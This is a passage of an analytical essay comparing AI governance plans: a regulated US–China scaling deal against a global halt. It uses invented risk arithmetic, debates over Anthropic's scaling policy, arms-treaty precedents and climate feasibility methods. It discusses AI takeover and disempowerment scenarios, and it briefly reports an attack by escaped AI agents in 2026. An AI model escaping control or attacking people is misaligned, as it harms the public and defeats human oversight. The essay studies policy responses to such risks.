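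One participant in a related discussion was far more optimistic, and guessed that doing a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research very well, once powerful AI is available to experiment on, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Another replied that much of the necessary work isn't ordinary research, and was baffled that so many people had given up on properly understanding how to build a limited, safe system. The two disagree enormously about how much a year of work with better AI would help, and neither cited a measurement.

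Soares still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts that it would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, in which case an especially competent and lucky humanity could survive. This depends on the evidence appearing before the AI is too dangerous to stop.

### Which assumptions would reverse the ranking?

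A small calculation can show what matters most in this dispute. Let d be the chance that the deal declines before the work is finished, k the chance of catastrophe if it declines, and h the chance of catastrophe if it holds:

risk = d × k + (1 − d) × h

The values of k and h are invented. Suppose k is 30% under Plan A and 40% under Plan S, because better AI has produced more safety research under A. Suppose h is 10% under Plan A and 3% under Plan S, because regulators have more chances to misjudge a step under A. Suppose d is 60% under both plans, about what Lifland's rate gives over ten years.

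| What changes | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 25% |
| The chance of decline is 20% for both | 14% | 10% |
| Better AI does no useful safety research (k is 40% for both) | 28% | 25% |
| Regulators approve more bad safety cases (h is 25% for A) | 28% | 25% |
| Plan S takes twenty years (d is 85% for S) | 22% | 34% |

Plan A starts out slightly safer, but any one of the next three changes makes Plan S safer. With the starting values of k and h, the two plans are equally risky when the chance of decline is 41%, or about 5% a year for ten years. Lifland's 9% a year is above that, which favors Plan A. But if an impaired deal protected people as well as an intact one, only dissolution would count as decline. The chance of decline would then fall to about 34%, and Plan S would be slightly safer. So the ranking could depend on how well an impaired deal protects people.

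The last row is the strongest point for Plan A. Plan S scales more slowly after its halt, so it needs the deal to last longer. Supporters of Plan S could reply that people would also do a lot of safety research in twenty years, even with today's AI, and that k would then be well below 40%. If k fell to 25%, the risk under Plan S would be about 22%, the same as under Plan A.

Mutually assured compute destruction also affects k. If it works, a collapse of Plan A destroys the computing power that countries have added since the deal, and the race restarts with fewer chips. If the kill switches fail, or a government disables them before leaving, the race restarts with much more computing power and with AI that is already close to dangerous. k could then be higher under Plan A than under Plan S, in which case Plan S would be better at any rate of decline. Thezvi reports that several readers worried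 about this.

Lifland accepts that if the risk of decline were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better. Even then he would want to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because people would otherwise remain exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects. If those dangers carried a risk of 0.1% a year, for example, waiting fifty years would add about five percentage points. That matters, but it's much less than most of the numbers in the table.

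The comparison also depends on which outcomes count as catastrophes. One critic thinks Plan A may be modestly better than Plan S at preventing extinction but worse at preventing permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of nearly all of the future. Kokotajlo's scenario ends with people handing control to AI in 2040, and the critic expects this to leave humanity with very little. Someone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe would set h much higher for Plan A.

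### What if governments removed the chips?

One reader suggested going further than MIRI's draft treaty by destroying much of the existing supply of AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. Lifland's argument depends on a race following quickly after a collapse, so it applies much less to this version of Plan S.

One of the authors replied that the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of secret projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips might matter in a world that had given up nearly all its chips, though it wouldn't matter much in one full of legal data centres. By 2040, talks on how to restart might be going nowhere, while the secret project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The author didn't think it was obvious which plan would turn out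 better.

A compromise that one contributor to the scenario calls Plan A* would heavily restrict the supply of chips but wouldn't try to stop research on algorithms, which would slow down anyway with so few chips for experiments. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would need fewer fine judgements than Plan A, since officials would mostly have to count chips. At Lifland's rate, though, the chance of an intact deal after 15 years is only 22–27%, so the chip limits would have to keep protecting people after the deal had weakened.

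### Is either plan sufficient and feasible?

Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5–20%, and the chance of a catastrophe even with it at about 15%. The earlier example in this report set the bar for sufficiency at a catastrophe risk of no more than 3%, and the bar for feasibility at a chance of at least 20%. By those standards, Plan A isn't sufficient, and it is feasible only at the top of Kokotajlo's range. If his 5–20% covers adoption alone, the chance that governments adopt the deal and keep it intact for ten years is about 2–8% at Lifland's rate.

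His 15% is also hard to reconcile with Lifland's rate unless a decline is usually survivable. If a deal has a 60% chance of declining within ten years, and a quarter of those declines lead to catastrophe, the risk from decline alone is 15%, before counting any risk from mistakes by regulators.

The plan still has value even though it fails both tests. Kokotajlo thinks a loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions. If the risk is 50%, Plan A would cut it by 35 percentage points, so even a 5% chance of Plan A happening would lower the expected risk by nearly two points. thezvi also quotes Greenblatt, who doesn't expect Plan A to happen but thinks it would still work reasonably well if it were implemented only in part or less well than planned. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest of the plan.

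Suppose Plan S would cut the risk by 45 points, to 5%. It would then be the better plan to campaign for if it were more than about four-fifths as likely to happen as Plan A. With numbers like these, people arguing over the two plans should spend at least as much time on which one governments would sign as on which one is safer.

It isn't obvious which is safer. According to thezvi, the authors think Plan S would be hard to get support for, and that people are more likely to keep to a deal that also makes them richer. In the scenario, Americans receive a fast-growing dividend from the AI economy. The critic who called Plan S easier pointed to human cloning, which most of the world has largely avoided, and to nuclear power as a partial example. But cloning was never worth trillions of dollars, and no general feared that a rival would use it to win a war.

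The balance of power is a particular problem for Plan A. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, and that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Plan S removes one of Washington's objections because it wouldn't require the United States to publish its research. It would freeze the American lead, however, and China may refuse that, although it might accept a frozen lead more easily than a growing one.

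Neither plan looks likely while the American president opposes "globalist" regulation. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 election and the new administration acts in 2029. thezvi compares this to the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020, which would have sounded absurd a few months earlier. The comparison is a fair reason to prepare a plan that nobody would adopt today, but it applies to both plans.

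The two plans also overlap. Both begin with a halt, and both need a deal between the United States and China, a count of the world's AI chips, inspections that each side trusts, a way to catch secret projects, and someone other than the developer to decide when training may resume. Governments could agree to the same first year without agreeing on whether to resume after it, and then decide once they know more about how well the inspections work and how much existing AI is helping researchers. Until then, they would have to put off two parts of Plan A, building new data centres and publishing the companies' algorithms, because new data centres would make a longer halt harder to keep and published algorithms can't be made secret again.

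## Why has common ground been so hard to find?

Supporters of Plan A and Plan S could agree on the first year of a treaty, and several of the people behind scaling policies have said that a well-enforced global pause would be safer than anything companies do alone. Yet the two camps have been arguing since 2023, sometimes bitterly. Better evidence might end their disagreements about facts, but experiments on AI models won't settle those about values, terminology or trust.

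### How hard is alignment, and how much risk is too much?

Suppose a strict scaling regime would give researchers five years to solve alignment, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% if they succeed and 50% if they don't. Someone who thinks the researchers have a 98% chance of succeeding will estimate the plan's risk at about 2%, while someone who gives them a 50% chance will estimate it at 25.5%. If both people would accept a risk of at most 3%, only the first will consider the plan sufficient, even though they disagree only about how hard alignment is.

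If both accepted the 2% estimate but one would tolerate a risk of at most 1%, they would disagree again, this time only about how much risk is acceptable.

The camps' estimates of the danger differ less than one might expect. Leahy and Gabe want to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) because they think there is a more than 10% chance that everyone dies otherwise. A commenter under their post noted that Amodei, who runs an AI company, had implied a 10–25% chance of catastrophe on a podcast, though not as a clear prediction. So someone who thinks the risk is above 10% might campaign to stop AI or run an AI company. The difference must come from how much risk they would accept, or from what they expect to happen if one company stops.

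Beliefs about difficulty also affect whether small improvements seem worth making. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky rejects what he calls a "logistic success curve", on which the world either adopts far better safety measures than anyone is on track for or is almost sure to meet disaster. A logistic curve is S-shaped:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − x))

Here x is the amount of safety effort and d is the difficulty, in arbitrary units. If d is 4.6 units above x, the chance of success is 1%. Adding one unit of effort raises it to less than 3%, but adding five raises it to 60%. If d equals x, the chance is 50%, and adding one unit raises it to 73%. People who think the world is at the bottom of the curve have good reason to ignore modest measures and try for something drastic. Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", which makes sense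 if small steps help.

Evidence could narrow the disagreement about how difficult AI safety is. If researchers kept predicting correctly how each new model would behave in untested situations, pessimists would have some reason to worry less. But the systems that matter most are the ones nobody can safely experiment on, so each side could still say that the results don't carry over to them.

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's experience is discouraging for supporters of conditional pauses, who hoped that a clear sign of dangerous capabilities would persuade nearly everyone, even people who disagreed about how hard AI safety is. In May 2025 the company switched on its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling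 evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross before they imposed serious risk, but late enough for campaigners to have a realistic chance of winning global action.

No measurement can show whether 1% or 3% is the right bar. A legislature could choose one, as legislatures do for other dangers, but people who wanted a lower bar would still think the plan was too risky.

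### Do small wins lead to bigger ones?

Hubinger expected early successes to give advocates more influence. Christiano similarly wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation but made effective regulation more likely. Karnofsky hoped company practices would set a minimum standard for the law if political will turned out to be strong. If it turned out to be weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

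In the competing model, governments pay attention to a new danger briefly, pass something and move on. If they pass a weak rule, officials feel they have dealt with the problem, and companies can point to the rule when asked for more. On this view, offering a government a modest option does the most harm when it might have accepted a strong one.

Karnofsky himself writes that scaling policies appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation seemed roughly at their peak. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun to warn publicly about catastrophe a few months earlier, and the British government was about to host its AI Safety Summit. thezvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who accused Anthropic and its staff of using their commitments to argue for voluntary promises while governments were more open to stricter rules.

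Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that the aim was to make laws more likely by showing that such rules worked inside companies. He accepted that this had failed because political will changed, other companies did little, and it is extremely hard to set precise thresholds years in advance. He saw the discovery of that last problem as something of a success, since a company can drop a bad voluntary rule more easily than a country can repeal a bad law. That last point is fair, but it doesn't address the criticism about timing.

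The invented comparison of a pause with a scaling regime shows how much the choice of model matters. With a 50% chance of adoption, the regime left an overall risk of 16%, down from 20%, and a direct campaign for a pause was better only if the pause had more than about a 22% chance. That assumed the regime would never lead to anything stronger. Suppose instead that, once adopted, it gives a later pause a 30% chance, and that the later pause would cut the risk from the regime's 12% to 2%:

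risk if the regime is adopted = 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%

overall risk = 0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 20% = 14.5%

A direct pause campaign now needs more than about a 31% chance of success to do better than a campaign for the regime. Someone who puts that chance at 25% should campaign for the pause if the regime is a dead end, and for the regime if it is a stepping stone.

Weak rules can even do harm if passing them prevents a later pause. Suppose the rules governments pass would cut the risk only from 20% to 17%, and that without them there would have been a 25% chance of a pause, which would cut the risk to 2%. The risk without the rules would then have been 15.5% (0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 20%), slightly lower than with them. On these assumptions, the weak rules do harm if they eliminate more than a 17% chance of a pause, while the strict regime, which cuts the risk to 12%, would have to eliminate more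 than a 44% chance. A supporter of small wins therefore has to care a great deal about how strong the first rule is.

History could eventually show which model is better. If the small-wins model is right, places with disclosure laws should pass stricter ones sooner than similar places without them. If weak rules make stronger ones less likely, legislators should keep citing the existing law as a reason to do nothing. The few cases so far point both ways. Company policies did influence laws, but not any that limit the pace of development. In early 2026 Hubinger wrote that people should now put less weight on his theory, because it depended on scaling policies turning into regulation and he thought this had become extremely unlikely. A few months later, several AI companies were asking for binding rules, though the attack on Hugging Face probably did more to cause this than the disclosure laws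 did.

### Does calling a pause unrealistic make it so?

A pause is an unusual policy to forecast because some forecasters can change its chances by what they say. Leahy and Gabe based their post *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on this. They argued that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, whatever their intentions. They said this had undermined their own calls for a stop. When they asked politicians and others for one, they were often told that they were in a minority and that most of the AI safety community thought there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to announce publicly that all progress towards AGI should stop, and they wanted safety staff at AI companies to repeat it.

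A commenter who didn't fully share their view gave an example from a US Senate hearing in May 2023. A senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that jobs were probably not Altman's worst fear. When pressed, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission because Altman hadn't mentioned extinction.

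Most of the other replies were critical. One compared supporting scaling policies to campaigning for a minimum wage of $15 an hour, because it is more likely to pass, while preferring $20. This is dishonest only if the campaigner hides the preference for $20. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams really believed that progress should stop. If they didn't, demanding that they confess would treat honest disagreement as evidence of dishonesty.

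Leahy and Gabe had also called Christiano's silence the loudest. On the same day, Christiano published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, in which he wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately and that a strong global pause would reduce the risk further than scaling policies. He didn't campaign for a pause, but he did state his view publicly.

A defender of scaling policies in the 2023 thread objected to asking scientists to endorse the most extreme policy just because it would work if a magic button could enact it. The defender compared this to requiring all climate scientists to call for an end to capitalism. Another participant replied that nobody had to endorse anything. An expert could write that a sufficiently good pause would solve the problem, and then that a different policy had the best chance in practice. The defender thought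 this was too subtle for the general public. The other participant then suggested leaving it off bumper stickers but including it in every detailed policy document.

People who think a pause would work but that governments won't adopt it should probably say both. If they leave out the first part, readers may conclude that they consider a pause a bad idea. People who instead think governments would carry out a pause badly oppose the pause they expect to get, and should say so.

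Speaking openly for a pause might also make the scaling regime less likely. In the invented example, each percentage point added to the pause's chance lowers risk by 0.18 points, and each point added to the scaling regime's chance lowers it by 0.08. If endorsements from well-known experts raised the pause's chance by 5 points, they would reduce risk overall as long as they lowered the scaling regime's chance by less than about 11 points. Someone who fears a larger backlash has a reason to stay quiet, but this fear is a guess about how an audience would react, and it is convenient for anyone who would find speaking up awkward.

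Karnofsky guessed that if Anthropic paused alone to raise the alarm, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would energise its rivals. He also thought that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. The commenter I.M.J. McInnis replied that companies don't have to take political will as given. McInnis wrote that Amodei had opened many of his essays by disparaging the idea of a pause, and could help by announcing that one was possible and desirable.

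The events of late 2026 support McInnis's narrower point that what prominent people say affects what others are willing to say. The other big laboratories endorsed a slowdown within hours of Amodei's essay, and investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay. But Amodei spoke after a frightening summer, and the same essay might have achieved much less in 2024. It also didn't persuade the president.

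An anonymous survey could test the charge of dishonesty fairly well. Researchers could ask staff at AI companies, funders and evaluation groups what they would want governments to do if they could choose, then compare the answers with what their organisations say in public.

### What did Anthropic promise?

Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things. Christiano and his critic disagreed about his tenfold claim partly because they had different policies in mind. One proposal in 2023 was to rename responsible scaling policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" so that nobody would think they were sufficient. Collman, who had objected to the word "scaling", suggested "responsible training and deployment policy".

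Hubinger's title caused a similar argument. He explained that by "pauses done right" he meant that scaling policies were the most effective way he knew of to implement a pause. A reader replied that the most effective known way might still not work. In many arguments between the camps, one side defends a policy as the best available while the other attacks it as insufficient, and both can be right.

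Disagreement over what "commitment" meant did more damage. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. In 2023, when someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read it. In 2026 he said he had only been describing what the text required, not promising that the text would stay the same. Habryka compared this to a website that tells a worried user it is committed to keeping private messages private, then changes its privacy policy a week later and sends the messages to strangers.

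Thomas partly agreed with the critics. He wrote that no version of the policy was especially clear about what a "commitment" was, and that the early ones had "ambiguities you could drive a truck through". He also thought many employees, himself included, had made the promises sound much firmer than they were. thezvi would prefer Anthropic to say it "intends" to do things.

Evidence has settled one part of the disagreement, whether Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance they would, and he and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, thezvi reports, the market stood at roughly zero. The six-week delay in November doesn't count as a forced pause, because no rule required it. Lost trust is harder to repair, because some critics now discount anything Anthropic promises, including promises that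 would meet their own demands.

### Who stands to gain?

Money makes the distrust worse. One commenter under Karnofsky's post was astonished that people had written "walls of text" about the new policy without mentioning that Amodei would become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and that Karnofsky would too, through his marriage. Habryka thinks the senior employees who vouched for the old policy gained a great deal from it, because it made working at Anthropic socially acceptable among people who worry about AI.

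Anthropic's ties extend well beyond the company. Karnofsky wants its outside reviewers to have no connection that could look like a conflict of interest. He admits this is difficult because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. When a safety researcher defends scaling policies, a pause advocate may reasonably wonder who pays for the research. Pause advocates have interests too, since their donations and reputations depend on the danger being urgent, though far less money is involved.

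A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and we can rarely tell what someone would have believed without it. Looking at what people said before they had the interest helps a little. Karnofsky described scaling policies as a route to regulation before he joined Anthropic, and Habryka, who is otherwise very critical of the company, calls him consistent over the years. But Karnofsky was already married to Anthropic's president in 2023, so he had an interest in the company even before he joined it.

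Interests can also distort the evidence. GovAI notes that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company into very costly protections or a pause. Anthropic used this to argue for loosening the policy, though a critic could use it to argue that somebody else should run the tests.

### Did if-then commitments displace efforts to slow AI?

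The fullest recent argument between the camps was in the comments under Karnofsky's post, mostly between him and Habryka. Habryka described a choice that the AI safety community made around 2023. Some people, including him, wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and should slow down. Others wanted if-then commitments, which people could accept without believing that AI was dangerous yet. He argued that most of the money and talent went to the second plan, in which METR and Apollo, another evaluation organisation, would develop the tests for the "if", and people in companies and governments would work on the "then".

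He judged the result a failure because no country had signed up, the few companies that tried anything similar regretted it, and nobody had worked out how to connect a capability test to a law. "If-then commitments are dead," he wrote, and he urged people to advocate rules that take effect immediately instead.

Karnofsky agreed that there had been far less political will than he had hoped, and that some of the original aims of scaling policies now looked untenable. But he thought this was an even stronger argument against movements for an immediate pause, since he had seen roughly no appetite for limiting the size of training runs. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at the point implied by Anthropic's original policy, because the world would have lost years of useful alignment research with almost no reduction in risk.

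Habryka replied that he hadn't meant a sudden pause in 2023, which he agreed was never feasible. He would have chosen to halt at about the capabilities he expects in early 2027. By direct regulation he meant measures such as these:

- making developers liable for harm, as the Californian bill SB 1047 would have done to some extent before the governor vetoed it in 2024
- moratoriums on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders and others have proposed, often for environmental reasons that Habryka thinks are confused
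- taxes on AI chips, and compulsory audits.

Karnofsky objected that this compared a broad category with a narrow one. He suggested comparing policies meant explicitly to slow AI with those built on scaling policies, or comparing two equally broad approaches. On either comparison, he thought the testing approach had achieved more, and he cited SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which gives developers detailed guidance on complying with the AI Act. Habryka, however, counted the AI Act itself on his own side, because its duties apply to every frontier developer straight away, not only after a trigger is met.

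Habryka and Karnofsky both have a point about the European rules. Another commenter noted that under the Code, companies may continue to develop a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", using methods much like those in a scaling policy. Companies must therefore assess the risk now, as Habryka wants, but must stop only if they find it unacceptable, as Karnofsky wants. This is close to common ground, but critics distrust risk assessments that companies make themselves.

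They also disagreed about how much effort had gone into the if-then plan. Habryka guessed that plans of this kind had taken about 60% of the field's talent and funding. Karnofsky replied that interest in evaluations was older than if-then commitments and didn't depend on them. Someone from METR wrote that only two or three of its employees had left full-time jobs in technical AI safety to join, while another participant listed more than a dozen employees who had been around the field for years. Habryka also claimed that most of Anthropic's safety work was organised around its scaling policy, but later lowered this to 15–20% of the company's work.

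Grant records and job histories could settle most of that. The central question is what the same people would have achieved by lobbying for liability laws or data-centre moratoriums, and those records couldn't show that. Habryka's list of promising measures includes a vetoed bill and several proposals that nobody has passed, so his alternative has no record of success either. It has also had far less money and staff, if he is right about where the resources went.

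The events of summer 2026, after this exchange, didn't clearly vindicate either man. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra when it reached the Critical threshold, so at least one if-then commitment still held. But an attack by escaped agents led to more of that year's pauses than any capability test did, and by autumn the heads of the companies were asking for the kind of direct slowdown that Habryka had wanted people to demand. The next state laws may be more informative. If California or New York adds a waiting period to its existing disclosure law, Karnofsky can fairly say that the first law made the stricter one easier to pass. If a state without such a law passes a strict limit first, it will be harder to argue that advocates needed to start with something weaker.

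## How can one search for such a path?

Habryka and Karnofsky were arguing about a choice people had already made. Someone searching for a path would instead start with many candidates and a rule for discarding them. Climate researchers have done this for decades, and one of their databases holds more than 1,200 scenarios. Three of their methods might help with AI, though the AI examples below are only illustrations. AI governance researchers also have their own methods, which so far rely more on argument than on data.

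### Discarding dead ends

Rosenbloom, Meadowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Dead-end Pathways*, offer decision-makers a quick test for proposals to cut carbon emissions. A dead end, in their sense, is an option that looks promising but can't reach the long-term goal unless people later retrace their steps. The usual question is how much an option cuts emissions today and at what price. They would check three other things, in this order:

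- depth, or whether the option could bring emissions close to zero
- breadth, or whether it could work at the scale it is meant for
- timeliness, or whether it could spread fast enough to meet targets for the middle of the century.

Running heavy lorries on compressed natural gas fails the depth check because, although it produces less carbon dioxide than diesel, getting near zero would mean replacing the vehicles. Heating homes with renewable gas fails on breadth because there isn't enough land and biomass for every house, though it might suit a niche. Capturing carbon from the air so that heavy industry can continue unchanged probably fails on timeliness. Renewable electricity passes all three checks. Rosenbloom and colleagues call these verdicts illustrative and want local studies before anyone relies on them.

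An AI plan would have depth if the remaining risk is below the acceptable level when everyone follows it. It would have breadth if it covers every country, company and training method that could cause the catastrophe, and it would be timely if it takes effect before anyone builds the dangerous system. Anthropic's six-week delay lacks depth, since Lifland estimates that it gains the world a few days. An American waiting period lacks breadth if Chinese companies are close behind. A treaty that needs inspection equipment nobody has built yet could take effect too late.

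The test is harder to use for AI because nobody can measure residual risk as one can tonnes of carbon. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will disagree at the first check. The test could also rule out a useful first step. Company scaling policies would have failed on depth in 2023, but Hubinger defended them as the start of a route to law. Unlike a gas lorry, which can't become an electric one, a company rule can become a statute, so it makes sense to test the whole route and check it for irreversible steps, such as publishing algorithms.

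### Looking at how similar plans turned out

Jewell and Cherp start with two ways of judging a plan, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished. Planners who take the inside view study the case in front of them, list the obstacles and work out how to overcome each one. Planners who take the outside view ignore most of the details and look at what happened in similar cases. People prefer the inside view, but Kahneman thought the outside view much more likely to be realistic if people apply both with equal skill. Extra detail can even make planners overconfident, and a scenario as vivid as AI 2040 could have the same effect on its readers.

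Jewell and Cherp combine the two views in what they call a feasibility space. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. Define the plan precisely, including where it would happen and by when.
2. Find past cases that resemble it in the ways that matter.
3. Measure what happened in each case on a common scale. For wind power, this might be the yearly growth as a share of all electricity, so that large and small countries are comparable.
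4. Plot the results against features that plausibly caused them, and mark the areas with many precedents, few or none.
5. Place the plan on the plot, then adjust for whatever is unusual about it.

They try this on an Australian plan to replace coal power with wind and solar. The decline in coal planned for 2021–2029 resembles Britain's in 1988–1998, and the decline planned for 2029–2040 resembles Britain's in 2007–2017 and France's move away from oil in 1974–1984. So there are precedents for the speed. But British coal use stagnated between its two declines, the later one happened while demand for electricity was shrinking, and France relied on nuclear power. The Australian plan includes neither falling demand nor nuclear power, so these precedents support it less than the speeds alone suggest.

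The choice of cases is the weak point. Researchers who insist on a close match have too few cases, but critics can call looser matches irrelevant. A worldwide decline in fossil fuels has no precedent, so one study looked at declines in individual countries and regions instead. It left out small electricity systems and declines caused by war or economic collapse.

A rough version for AI might ask how long rivals keep to a deal that limits a decisive weapon.

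| Treaty | In force | First open crisis | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships) | 1923 | 1934, Japan gives notice | 1936 |
| ABM Treaty (missile defences) | 1972 | 1983, the US spots a banned Soviet radar | 2002 |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 1988 | 2014, the US accuses Russia of a breach | 2019 |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2011 | 2023, Russia suspends its participation | 2026 |

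All four treaties lasted more than ten years before an open crisis. Lifland's rate of decline gives an AI deal a 36–42% chance of being intact after ten years. If each treaty had independently faced that rate, the chance of all four lasting that long would have been about 2–3%. This suggests he may be too pessimistic. With the invented numbers used earlier to compare Plan A with Plan S, a more durable deal favours Plan S.

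This is weak evidence, though. These treaties are well known partly because they lasted. SALT II (1979) and START II (1993) never entered into force, and adding them would make the count four out of six. The Soviet Union had also started building its radar years before anyone saw it. Better algorithms can make an AI limit useless much sooner than a country can build a battleship, which takes years. A proper study would need dozens of cases, chosen by a rule written down before anyone looked at the outcomes.

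### Scoring plans on several dimensions

*A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) scores scenarios instead of searching for precedents one at a time. It uses 24 indicators in five dimensions: geophysical, economic, technological, socio-cultural and institutional. It rates each indicator as a low, medium or high concern for each decade. For example, retiring more than 20% of the world's coal power prematurely within a decade is a medium concern, and retiring more than 50% is a high one. The thresholds come from historical data and earlier research.

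They applied this to 90 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. Institutions were clearly the biggest concern. Many scenarios were technologically feasible but assumed very fast emissions cuts in regions whose governments might not be able to carry them out. *Finding a feasible path* (2021), a brief from IIASA, the Austrian institute where Brutschin works, explains why. The models are built to find the cheapest cuts, which are often in developing countries, and don't include whether those countries have the institutions to make them. The brief suggests that richer countries could do more of the work.

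Brutschin and colleagues also found that early action is more disruptive at first but raises fewer concerns later in the century. Delay gives countries time to build more coal plants and leaves them more dependent on unproven technology.

Both findings probably have parallels in AI. Even if every chip is easy to count, Plan A requires regulators to judge safety cases correctly for years, and there are few precedents for that. Each year of delay also adds chips and better algorithms that a later limit would have to deal with. But delay may also bring better inspection tools and more political will, so the second parallel is less certain.

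Jewell and Cherp point out that experts may mean different things by "public acceptance" when they score electric cars and solar power, so the scores aren't comparable. Combining scores is even harder. Brutschin and colleagues use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, to limit how far a good score can make up for a bad one. This works when high numbers are good, but can fail when they mean more concern. If low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, a plan with four medium concerns scores 2, while a plan with two low and two high concerns scores about 1.7 and looks better. One high concern could be enough to block an AI treaty, so the worst score is a better guide than any average.

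Brutschin and colleagues use their scores to find where a scenario is likely to run into trouble, not to give a final judgement on whether it is feasible. Scores used this way would be useful for AI plans too.

### Reasoning backwards and comparing scenarios

The following methods have all been proposed for AI or used on it. Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory* recommends starting from the goal of existential security, a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, either permanently or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. Any such state is an "endgame", and a theory of victory combines an endgame with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

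This quickly exposes plans with no clear ending, such as the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. Some plans to build advanced AI first have the same gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, asks how an American national AI project would end. It asks whether destroying rivals' nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough, and whether the project could aim for one specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence, so that its AI would be less capable and less dangerous. Supporters of such a project should be able to answer these questions before it begins.

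Reasoning backwards is much less useful for predicting whether anyone will take the route. Soon after the first nuclear weapons, people proposed two clear endgames, an international moratorium on developing them and a monopoly that one country would enforce alone, but neither happened.

Other researchers compare strategies across possible worlds. The worlds in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) differ in how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives.

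| Strategy | Where it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | Easier alignment, more time | Needs countries to cooperate |
| Strategic advantage | Less time or moderate difficulty, with cooperation unlikely | Carries the most risk of its own |
| Global moratorium | Very hard alignment or extremely little time | Least viable |

So a moratorium may be necessary in the worlds where there is least time to arrange one. This is the same trade-off as in the 2023 comment, and the analysis doesn't remove it.

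Nobody knows which of these worlds we are in, and choosing the best strategy for the most likely one can be a mistake. A reader objected that cooperative development is best only if alignment is almost certainly easy, because a catastrophe would be so much worse than an unnecessary moratorium, unless the moratorium might permanently prevent good AI. Suppose cooperative development has a 1% chance of catastrophe if alignment is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. If there's a 10% chance that alignment is hard, the overall risk is 5.9%. The risk is below 3% only if the chance that alignment is hard is below about 4%.

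*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and not in others, and that planners must decide which scenarios are more likely. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes postponing that decision by using Robust Decision Making, a method for planning under deep uncertainty that tests each strategy in hundreds of plausible futures to find out where it fails. The paper argues that scaling policies are good at controlling what one company deploys but weak at adapting when conditions change worldwide.

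The earlier comparison of Plan A and Plan S is a small example, with five futures instead of hundreds. One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best plan in the same future.

| Future | Plan A's regret | Plan S's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0 points | 3 points |
| Deals rarely decline | 4 | 0 |
| Better AI does no useful safety research | 3 | 0 |
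| Regulators approve more bad safety cases | 3 | 0 |
| Plan S takes twenty years | 0 | 12 |

Plan S is safer in three of the five futures, but its worst regret is 12 points and Plan A's is 4, so a cautious planner might choose Plan A. If we leave out the last future, Plan S's worst regret falls to 3 points and it becomes the cautious choice. Planners who use this method can avoid arguing about probabilities, but they can have nearly the same argument about which futures to include.

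IAPS's *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* compares nine broad visions to help people find policy objectives that make sense under several of them. It considers takeover by misaligned AI, wars caused by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. Covering all three matters for the search because a plan that lowers one of these risks can raise another. For example, a single international AI project would end that competition, but whoever controlled it would have enormous power.

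### Asking experts, opponents and officials

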